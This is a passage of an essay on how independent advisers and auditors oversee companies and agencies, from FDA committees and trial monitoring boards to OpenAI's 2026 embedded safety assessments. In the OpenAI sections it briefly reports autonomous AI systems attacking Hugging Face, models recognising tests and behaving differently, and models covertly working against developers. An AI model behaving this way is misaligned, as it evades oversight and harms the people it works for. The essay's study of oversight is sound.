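Bryson thought this a serious loss. In her view, the council was supposed to include people Google would never employ, and a seat on it gave James no power over the company's products because the council was never meant to have executive control. She expected the disadvantaged groups on whose behalf the protesters had acted to be less safe without the stress test. The protesters, however, objected to the standing that a seat at Google would give James and her opinions. Both could be right, because a member with no vote can improve a policy and also gain prestige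 from being invited. The council gave no advice, so nobody can say whether its mix of members would have produced the sharp criticism Google said it wanted.

The episode shows how little protection a one-year appointment gave the members. Google had chosen all eight privately, without involving its staff or any outside institution. When the criticism came, nobody was obliged to defend the council, and Google ended all the appointments to escape a dispute about one or two of them.

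### Shares as pay in biotechnology

Biotechnology firms used scientific advisory boards long before AI companies did, and these boards depend on the company by design. A young firm with little cash and nothing to sell commonly pays its advisers partly in shares or stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed when the options are granted. Options usually vest, meaning the adviser earns them in instalments over several years of service. An adviser who leaves early or is dismissed normally loses the remaining instalments.

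Suppose an adviser has options to buy 20,000 shares at $2 each. If the firm's drug succeeds in a trial and the share price reaches $12, the options are worth $200,000. If the adviser spots a flaw that ends the programme and the price falls to 50 cents, the options are worth nothing. The adviser loses nothing more if the price falls from 50 cents to zero, so options reward a gamble more than caution.

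Investors have good reason to accept this, because a share of the gains encourages a professor to work hard to make the drug succeed. But the same contract is a poor way to pay someone whose job is to tell the firm when to stop, especially if continuing would harm patients or bystanders who own no shares.

*Company-Scientist Locational Links* (Audretsch and Stephan, 1996) examines the prospectuses of 54 biotechnology firms that went public between March 1990 and November 1992. The prospectuses named 445 university scientists with ties to the firms, or about eight per firm, and many of them were members of scientific advisory boards. In about 70% of the links, the scientist and the firm worked in different regions. Founders were more likely than advisers to live near the firm.

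They suggested that academic scientists do three things for such a firm: bring in knowledge from university laboratories, help choose the direction of research, and signal to investors that the science is sound. A founder who passes on new techniques at the bench has to be near the firm, but an adviser who attends a few meetings a year or mainly lends a famous name to the prospectus does not. The distances therefore suggest that much of an advisory board's value lies in occasional guidance and reputation. But the study did not measure whether firms with better boards developed better drugs, and it covered only firms that had gone public, over a period of less than three years.

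Investors trust the signal because they assume a distinguished scientist would not risk a reputation on bad science, but the options give the scientist a financial reason to take that risk.

### What American law requires of public advisers

The US government has stricter rules for its advisers than any company has to follow for theirs. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 because it was worried about the number and cost of advisory committees and about private interests using them to steer policy. The Act covers most committees that include outsiders and advise a federal agency or the president.

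Under the Act, a committee needs a written charter before it can meet, and the charter generally expires after two years unless the government renews it. The membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and suited to the committee's task. The agency must announce meetings in advance, open them to the public and make the minutes and papers available, though it can close a meeting to protect, for example, trade secrets or classified information. Committees may only advise unless a statute or the president gives them a further role.

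An industry committee under these rules could not easily have hidden a second research programme run by lawyers. The requirement of balance would have helped Google less, because the Act does not specify which views a committee has to balance. Someone applying the requirement might have argued for including a conservative such as James, and the employees who signed the petition would have replied that some points of view are not entitled to a seat.

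It also leaves the government with much of the control. The agency usually picks the members, and a federal official must approve each agenda and can adjourn a meeting. In a 2004 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies reviewed the financial interests of people they appointed as individual experts, but generally not those of "representatives", who speak for a group with a stake in the matter. Some agencies had appointed experts as representatives and so had not checked them for conflicts of interest.

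The Act also does not give members secure tenure. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines, saying that conflicts of interest had plagued it. An official who wants different advice can thus replace advisers by complaining about their independence, whether or not the complaint is sound.

Companies may try to influence the advice even when a public body appoints the advisers. Glantz and colleagues investigated how tobacco companies tried to shape *Clearing the Smoke*, a 2001 report on supposedly less harmful tobacco products. The report came from the Institute of Medicine, an American body that advised on health policy and that the industry did not control.

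### The dispute over the UN's scientific panel on AI

In 2026 these problems arose together in an argument about the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which governments had designed to be independent. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel assesses research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI and has no power to regulate.

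The selection was far more open than Google's. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to Secretary-General António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres recommended 40 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. They serve as individuals, and no country has more than two. Besides its annual report, the panel can write short briefs on subjects it chooses, which gives it some control over its agenda.

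Governments negotiated how strict the rules on conflicts of interest should be. One draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts, while another required disclosure at nomination and throughout a member's service. Members must now disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel.

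Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that these countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel's administration, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping the panel independent of large technology companies, yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. Governments also failed to agree on how the panel would make its internal rules, and adopted a vague resolution instead. At the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, a meeting of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

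The first public objection concerned a state rather than a company. Ukraine abstained when the General Assembly appointed the members, and, according to the United Nations account of the meeting, its representative alleged that the expert nominated by Russia helped manage a leading state-owned bank.

The preliminary report of the UN Scientific Panel on AI named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It did not say how much each had given or on what conditions, and it included no declarations of the members' interests. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that none of this was evidence of capture, but that the panel was asking the public to trust its members simply because they were scientists.

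Tucker and colleagues compared how three other bodies handle their experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps the declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. They wanted the UN panel to publish individual declarations, as the medicines agency does, and to add a conflicts committee with rules requiring members to withdraw from matters in which they have an interest. They also proposed that donors pay into a common pool, and that the UN separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat, which sits in a UN office that promotes its own policies.

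The field is small enough that the critics also have ties, which they disclosed. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

The accusation became sharper in September, when Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose work the panel assesses. He also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts".

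In response to doubts about independence, the UN argues that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep the advice impartial, that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and that no UN office reviews or approves the findings. Kahl (2026) reports in *One Expert, Many Seats*, a November newsletter article, that the UN also assessed candidates' declarations of interest and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal, before nominating them.

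This answer is consistent with admitting that conflicts exist, since an institution may know about a conflict and have dealt with it. But it lacks the published detail that Tucker and colleagues demanded so that outsiders could judge whether the remedy was adequate. If the UN publishes the declarations and the recusals, outsiders will be able to settle much of the dispute by reading them.

Kahl admires the UN's screening but thinks that institutions examine an adviser's roles one at a time, so each can follow its own rules while none considers how the roles interact. His example is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel. Bengio is also on the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British programme that funds research on AI safety, and leads a project at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, which has a grant from the programme of up to £697,756. A minister told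 the House of Lords that the advisory board has no role in choosing grants, but did not say what interests its members had declared. Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio, and an expert this prominent will inevitably hold several appointments.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The best measurements come from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve drugs, because their members vote and must disclose financial interests. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 such committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, yet only 1% of members were recused from a matter. Excluding the votes of people with conflicts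 would have made the results less favourable to the drug at most meetings about a particular product, but would not have changed the majority at any of them.

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined a larger set of votes, cast by nearly 1,400 committee members between 1997 and 2011, and distinguished between kinds of financial tie. Members with no financial ties voted for a company's drug about 52% of the time, compared with about 63% for members with ties only to that company and about 84% for members who sat on an advisory board for that company but for none of its competitors. Members with ties both to the company and to its competitors showed no bias in the company's favour.

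Companies may invite scientists who already think well of their products, so these figures do not prove that money changed anybody's vote. This hardly matters to someone choosing a panel, because an adviser who favours the company is a problem whether the money or the favourable opinion came first. The results support excluding people with an exclusive tie to the company under review, above all its own advisers, and worrying less about those who have worked for several rivals. This gives some reason for concern about UN panel members employed by a single technology firm. But the bias could be much smaller on the UN panel, because its 40 members write a general report, while the FDA's committees vote on one company's product at a time.

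Disclosure by itself has weaker support than its popularity suggests. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had examined it closely. When the experimenters paid the advisers more for high estimates and kept this secret, the average suggestion was about $20. When the volunteers knew how the advisers were paid, it rose to about $24, perhaps because the advisers felt freer to exaggerate after a warning or expected the volunteers to discount their advice. The volunteers did discount it, but too little, and their own estimates also rose slightly. Scientists with reputations to protect may behave differently from students guessing at coins. Still, the experiment is a good reason to use disclosure to help someone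 else decide whether an adviser should be excluded or recused, rather than to rely on disclosure alone.

The evidence on control of the agenda consists of cases, and the tobacco board is the strongest. Its members were eminent and free to choose grants, but this did not help smokers because the board could not take up the question that mattered or see the research that bypassed it. Both failures would have been addressed by a right to choose its own subjects and a rule that no study may carry a panel's name without its review, and neither measure would burden a company much unless it had something to hide.

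Secure terms for advisers have the least evidence behind them. A rule allowing dismissal only for misconduct would have made it harder for Kennedy to replace the vaccine committee in a day. It might not have saved Google's council, because thousands of the company's employees would not accept one of the council's members. A company cannot make a council's advice useful by barring itself from dissolving the council.

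## What the advisers are allowed to see

The cigarette industry's advisory board could not object to special projects it did not review. Similarly, any company that chooses what its advisers see largely determines what they can advise on.

When an AI company asks a biologist to test a model, it may provide the version customers will use or one without safeguards, may or may not explain how it trained the model, and may allow three days or three months. Poor access mostly makes a model look safer than it is. The company has to deal with any danger the biologist finds in three days, but finding none may only mean that the test was too short. A company that wants a clean report therefore gains by keeping the test brief. AGMAI largely avoided this problem because it advised on papers that OpenAI meant to publish anyway, and its members accepted only the obvious confidentiality requirements.

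### The monitoring committee of a clinical trial

In some drug trials, the advisers see more than the company does. When a trial is double-blind, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, since knowing could change how they behave and what they report. The sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, doesn't know either. But a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the outcome, looks at the results as they come in. It does this in case the drug is killing people or works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving others a placebo.

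A statistician from outside the sponsor's trial team unblinds the data and prepares a report for the committee, which usually meets in two sessions. In the open session, the sponsor's staff discuss matters such as recruitment and missing records, without learning how patients fared on each treatment. They then leave, and the committee compares the two groups in a closed session. It recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial, and the sponsor decides. If the committee recommends continuing, it normally does not reveal the figures behind that recommendation.

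Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% threshold will wrongly detect an effect 5% of the time. With three evenly spaced looks at the same threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 11%. In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a way to limit this risk, which requires very strong evidence early in a trial and less as data from more patients come in.

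O'Brien and Fleming's method uses z, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error (the amount by which chance alone would typically make them differ). A single test at the 5% threshold requires a z of at least 1.96 in either direction. In a trial with K looks, the boundary for z at look k is C × √(K/k), where C is a constant that keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. For three looks, C is about 2.004, which gives boundaries of 3.47, 2.45 and 2.00.

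Suppose a trial will enrol 3,000 patients, half on the drug and half on a placebo, and that 15% die on the drug and 20% on the placebo.

| Look | Deaths on placebo | Deaths on drug | z | Boundary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 of 500 | 75 of 500 | 2.08 | 3.47 | Continue |
| 2 | 200 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 | 2.94 | 2.45 | Stop, because the drug works |
| 3 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | 2.00 | None |

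At the first look z is already above 1.96, which would tempt a sponsor that saw it to announce a success. The committee recommends continuing because the drug group has had 75 deaths and would have needed about 59 or fewer to cross the boundary. At the second look the death rates are the same, but with twice as many patients, chance is a much less plausible explanation for the difference. Stopping then spares 500 future patients the placebo and prevents about 25 deaths among them.

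The trial's planners set the boundaries before anyone has results, so nobody can move them to suit the results. The boundaries are still only guidelines, and a committee may recommend continuing after the results cross one, for example to learn more about side effects, or stopping because of a harm that no boundary covers.

In March 2021 AstraZeneca publicly resisted the committee monitoring its Covid-19 vaccine. On 22 March the company announced that the vaccine had been 79% effective in a large American trial, based on cases up to 17 February. The committee had seen later cases, and wrote to the company and to US government agencies that these put the figure between 69% and 74%. It complained that AstraZeneca had chosen the most favourable number over the most recent and complete one. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a US agency involved in the trial, made the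 concern public within hours, and within three days AstraZeneca issued a new figure of 76%. The correction was modest, and the vaccine still looked effective. But nobody could have demanded the correction without seeing the later data, and the committee could take its concern to government agencies as well as to the company.

Sponsors sometimes go further and end a trial without the committee's backing, which the committee cannot prevent even with full access to the results. In 2004 the US National Institutes of Health stopped a trial of oestrogen in nearly 11,000 women because of an increased risk of stroke, although the trial's monitoring board was divided on whether to stop. The drug company Pharmacia closed a trial of a blood-pressure drug about two years early for commercial reasons, which left it unclear whether the drug was as good as older ones.

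An AI company can't copy all of this. It has to watch its models closely to build them, so it can't be blind to the results, and questions about a model's safety can seldom be answered with one number. It can still agree in advance what its advisers will see and which findings would lead them to recommend a pause, and it can have someone outside the product team prepare the evidence.

### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers

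DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, tried giving outsiders broad access soon after it began working with British hospitals. In 2016 it appointed nine unpaid Independent Reviewers to scrutinise its health unit. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the group, which included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. The reviewers could examine the unit's agreements with hospitals, its security and its product plans, and question its staff. DeepMind also gave them a budget to commission their own work, which they spent partly on an outside security audit. They published a report every year.

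The Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury. In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law in doing so. DeepMind's reviewers published their first report the same week and criticised the company for doing too little at the start to involve patients and the public. In their second report, in June 2018, they wanted DeepMind to be clearer about how it would make money from health care and about its relationship with Google. They also worried that it might gain too much market power over hospitals that came to depend on its systems.

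In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel ended. The company said that a panel designed for a British unit did not suit a global health business. This was reasonable, but Google could have widened the reviewers' remit or set up a similar body for the new business. The reviewers had been able to ask about almost anything inside DeepMind Health, but they lost that access through a decision about the unit's place in Google, a subject they had just raised.

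The panel is good evidence that a company can show outsiders its contracts and product plans, let them publish criticism, and keep operating. It is weaker evidence that this access made patients safer, because the regulator investigated the Royal Free independently of the panel.

### OpenAI's promise of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, autonomous AI systems from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to audit the incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that the usual outside tests could not have caught the problem, because evaluators generally received the final version of a model shortly before its release and this incident arose much earlier in development. A company's own staff may use a dangerous model for months before customers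 do, and much of the risk depends on how the company monitors it, which testers cannot learn from the model alone. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to do deeper evaluations itself, but the point about timing doesn't depend on its motives.

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems, after its rival Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for the work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, structured arguments that it manages the risks of an activity adequately. Assessors would check whether the evidence supported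 the argument and whether staff had respected its conditions, both during training and after release. The company would have time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

Apollo welcomed the commitments but warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

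### The letter from three dismissed researchers

Outside assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look. In early October, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all members of its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni also took part. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

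On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to three OpenAI bodies they considered responsible for overseeing safety: the board's Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking information to the press and wrote that they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. They maintained that Korbak had followed the existing rules for working with METR while OpenAI was still writing policies for an unprecedented investigation. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and had consulted managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove the access, which it had failed to do. When she opened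 a sensitive message by accident, she had reported it within minutes.

They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They feared the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give auditors "much more limited access and scope".

OpenAI's account was different and much less detailed. It accused the three of mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations but did not give specific reasons. The company also did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. Korbak, however, said OpenAI had told him verbally that he was losing his job over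 how he communicated with METR. On 9 October the company publicly accused the three of a "significant breach of trust" and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers have their reputations to defend, and OpenAI could be withholding details to protect other people's privacy or because the details are weak. A company must also be able to dismiss someone who really does leak its secrets. But the letter is useful evidence of how an oversight body comes to hear bad news. The three researchers were already former employees, and colleagues had begun to exchange rumours about them, when they wrote to these bodies in a public letter. They complained that nobody had asked them about an allegation concerning a memo to the board, so any committee member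 who had heard it had probably heard only one side.

Their warning about frightened colleagues does not depend on their innocence either. If employees cannot tell which conversations with METR are part of the job and which are grounds for dismissal, careful employees will have fewer of them, and the assessors will not know what they missed. A written rule would solve much of this problem with little effort, and it would also make it easier for OpenAI to dismiss someone who broke it.

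### The access on offer in November

OpenAI kept working with the auditors. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each would examine a different subject.

| Assessor | Subject | What it can see | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
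| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Needs confirmation to publish what staff say |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Models' internal workings | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | First phase covers a single run |
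| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | A handful of models with their raw reasoning; selected tests | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff would work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. They would be unpaid, though OpenAI would cover computing costs and had to approve each staff member. Transluce wrote that their access was "not comparable" to an employee's. They could ask OpenAI for more, and Transluce would publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce would control its report, subject to redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

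Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allowed it six people on site for four months. It also gave Apollo the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called "meta-transparency". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the agreement's disclosure terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding was unfavourable. Apollo could publish what it learned from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. This guards against repeating an engineer's mistake as fact, but it also lets OpenAI refuse to confirm something true but embarrassing. In that case, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined, but not what the employee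 had said.

Critics compared this with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who was not on an approved list contacted Apollo, Apollo had to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thought interviews mattered because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. An employee with a safety concern is unlikely to raise it first with an assessor who must inform the company, especially six weeks after the dismissals.

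OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations yet existed, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with assessors, said they would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, considered the partners credible and the investigations valuable, and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. But he noticed that OpenAI described the programme as fulfilling commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He concluded that the programme fell short of the pledge, and the evidence clearly supports him, because an employee does not normally need the company's permission to talk to a colleague.

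The dispute grew in early December, when Alex Meinke of Apollo said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence decisions while talks continued. Nightingale judged the access too limited to test the claims OpenAI had asked Apollo to assess. Chen's reply leaves open wider access later, but it also confirms that Apollo was still negotiating over what it could see almost three weeks after the announcement. Apollo's right to describe its conditions did at least allow the public to learn of the disagreement before any report appeared.

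### Grades of access

Promises of "deep" or "employee-like" access are hard to check because the terms have no agreed meaning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions.

At the first level, which reflects the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. At the third and fourth, they make progressively fewer assumptions, and at the fourth they can rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.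 They consider the third and fourth not yet feasible.

The scale distinguishes seeing secret material from being able to support a broad conclusion. OpenAI's assessors can read raw reasoning and training records that outsiders have rarely seen, which resembles the second level. But they study separate, narrow subjects, and their combined work is not a review of how OpenAI manages risk. Auditors might also need governance records, figures on how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff for such a review. An audit goes out of date when the company changes the model, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

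Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and would benefit from more demand for them. The levels are a proposal, and the paper cannot show that audits at the second level catch more dangers than those at the first. Still, if a company named the level it was offering, critics could hold it to something more definite than a comparison with its employees.

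### The companies' case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things from the public. A detailed account of how a model gets around a safeguard could help an attacker before engineers fix the flaw. Training methods are valuable to competitors, and an assessor who works with several companies might accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another. METR, for example, has assessed both Anthropic and OpenAI. Employees also write candidly on Slack about colleagues and personal matters that have nothing to do with safety. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more scrutiny, accept that many details relevant to safety should stay confidential.

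Secrecy can protect the quality of the evidence. In 2015 Orexigen, which made a weight-loss drug, disclosed early results from a trial of the drug's effect on the heart. When a quarter of the heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths needed for the final analysis had occurred, the drug appeared to reduce them by 41%. By the halfway point the apparent reduction was only 12%, which could easily have been due to chance. The disclosure had by then compromised the trial, which ended early. It came from the company, which had a commercial interest in the good news, and not from the monitoring committee.

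Most of these reasons justify limiting what advisers publish, but far fewer justify limiting what they see. A monitoring committee, for example, sees everything relevant and keeps it confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict agreement, or that an AI system could summarise documents too sensitive to share. Companies already let financial auditors and prospective buyers inspect their records on similar terms. Each additional reader raises the risk of a leak, which is a reason to give a few assessors deep access rather than give many assessors shallow access. That risk is a weak reason to ban unplanned conversations between vetted assessors and employees who know the same secrets.

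Redaction is harder to judge from outside, since a company can call an embarrassing finding confidential and may sincerely believe it. Under Transluce's terms, the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a model's release, will receive the complete findings, so its members can compare them with what OpenAI let Transluce publish. Transluce can also take complaints about redactions directly to the committee. Everyone else will have the redacted report and whatever Transluce can say about the gaps.

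## What makes an executive answer the advice

An executive can ignore even an adviser who has seen all the evidence. Company law leaves the decision with the directors and the people they appoint, so most advisers can only make it harder for executives to reject their advice or leave it unanswered.

Advisers have five main ways to make an executive answer their advice. Publishing the advice lets outsiders compare it with what the organisation did, as they could when OpenAI responded to AGMAI. A recorded vote reduces a long discussion to a number, which an executive can't easily reinterpret. A deadline makes it obvious when the executive hasn't replied, and a rule that the executive must give reasons for refusing produces a statement that other people can check. Advisers can also resign and withdraw the credibility they lent the organisation.

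Suppose a panel tells a company to delay a product by three months. If the advice was private, the chief executive can ignore it and launch on time. If the panel voted 9 to 1, published the vote and has a right to an answer within 60 days, the chief executive can still launch on time, but has to explain publicly why nine experts are wrong. The only consequence may be embarrassment, which should deter an organisation that needs the trust of regulators or voters from rejecting advice more than it deters one whose customers want the product anyway.

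### How often the FDA follows its committees

The best measurements of non-binding advice come from the FDA, which has more than 30 advisory committees, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). The FDA can consult one before it decides whether to approve a drug, change its label or withdraw it. The company and the agency's staff present their analyses in public, patients and other outsiders can comment, and the members usually vote on a question the agency has written. The vote does not bind the FDA, but federal drug law gives the agency 90 days to tell those affected what it has decided, or why it has not decided, and requires it to document its reasons.

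Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which committees voted on a drug or medical device. For each meeting, they chose one yes-or-no question and compared the majority's answer with what the FDA did over the following year. The agency went against the committee 22% of the time. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reports that of these disagreements, the FDA was stricter than the committee in 62 cases and more lenient in 21.

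The FDA is less cautious relative to its advisers than those numbers suggest, because committees vote yes far more often than no, which gives the agency more chances to be stricter. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports a small difference in rates: the FDA was stricter after 23% of favourable votes and more lenient after 19% of unfavourable ones.

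The FDA was slowest to act on advice about safety measures, such as adding a warning to a product or withdrawing it. Committees voted on such measures at 27 of the meetings, and Brennan reports that in 12 of these cases the agency had not taken the recommended step a year later.

For *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023), Daval, Teng and colleagues read the minutes of 409 meetings that 18 drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. They checked the FDA's decisions one year after each vote and again on 30 November 2022, when some drugs had had more than a decade to win approval. By the later date, the FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. The table compares the two studies.

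| Votes and follow-up | FDA agreed after a favourable vote | FDA agreed after an unfavourable vote | FDA agreed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: drugs and devices, one year | 77% | 81% | 78% |
| Daval and colleagues: new drugs, one year | 85% | 88% | 86% |
| Daval and colleagues: new drugs, to November 2022 | 97% | 67% | 88% |

The last two rows describe nearly the same votes. A year after a committee voted against them, the FDA had approved 8 of 66 new drugs. By November 2022 it had approved 20 of the 60 that remained after Daval and colleagues excluded six drugs that a committee had later voted for. Many of these approvals came years after the vote, when companies may have had better evidence, so the agency was not overruling its advisers in all of them. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after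 an unfavourable one.

The FDA rarely went back to the committee with the new evidence. It held a second vote on only eight drugs, six of which the committee had initially opposed. The committee supported all eight the second time, and the FDA approved them.

### Why agreement is not influence

An agreement rate of 88% is less impressive than it sounds. By November 2022 the FDA had approved 162 of the 207 new drugs in the last row of the table, so a committee that always voted yes would have matched the agency in 78% of cases.

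The FDA approved 97% of the drugs its committees supported and only 33% of those they opposed. The votes clearly distinguish strong applications from weak ones, but they may not have caused the FDA's decisions. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations that would all produce the same figures: the advisers may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may organise the meeting to favour the decision it wants.

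Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA disagreed with its advisory committees more often when the committee itself was divided. A split panel may persuade the agency less, but any two groups of experts might also differ on a drug that splits a panel. They found no link between media coverage and disagreement, which counts a little against the idea that the FDA follows its committees for fear of bad publicity. But journalists also tend to cover the hardest cases, where disagreement is most likely.

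The FDA can also choose which drugs to ask about. According to FAS's *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, the agency referred 55% of the drugs it approved to a committee in 2010, but 6% in 2021. An agency that consults its advisers mainly when it expects their support or cannot decide will usually agree with them, regardless of how much it values advice in general.

An executive can also overrule a committee without ignoring it. In 2019 the FDA's cancer committee voted 8–5 to wait for a larger trial before approving selinexor, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The FDA approved it anyway, partly on confidential early data from the larger trial's monitoring board. A committee member objected that the agency should have waited until those data were public.

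Measuring influence properly would require recording the agency's view before the meeting and checking whether it changed afterwards, which neither study did. Nobody knows how many close decisions the committees sway, but they probably sway some, because the FDA has little reason to spend money on a public meeting that could embarrass it if it never intends to listen.

### Aducanumab

In November 2020 the FDA's committee on drugs for the nervous system voted almost unanimously against aducanumab, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Three researchers from the panel repeated their case in the medical journal JAMA the following March, as Alzforum's *Advisory Committee Again Urges FDA to Vote No on Aducanumab* reported. They did not think Biogen's trials gave persuasive evidence that the drug worked.

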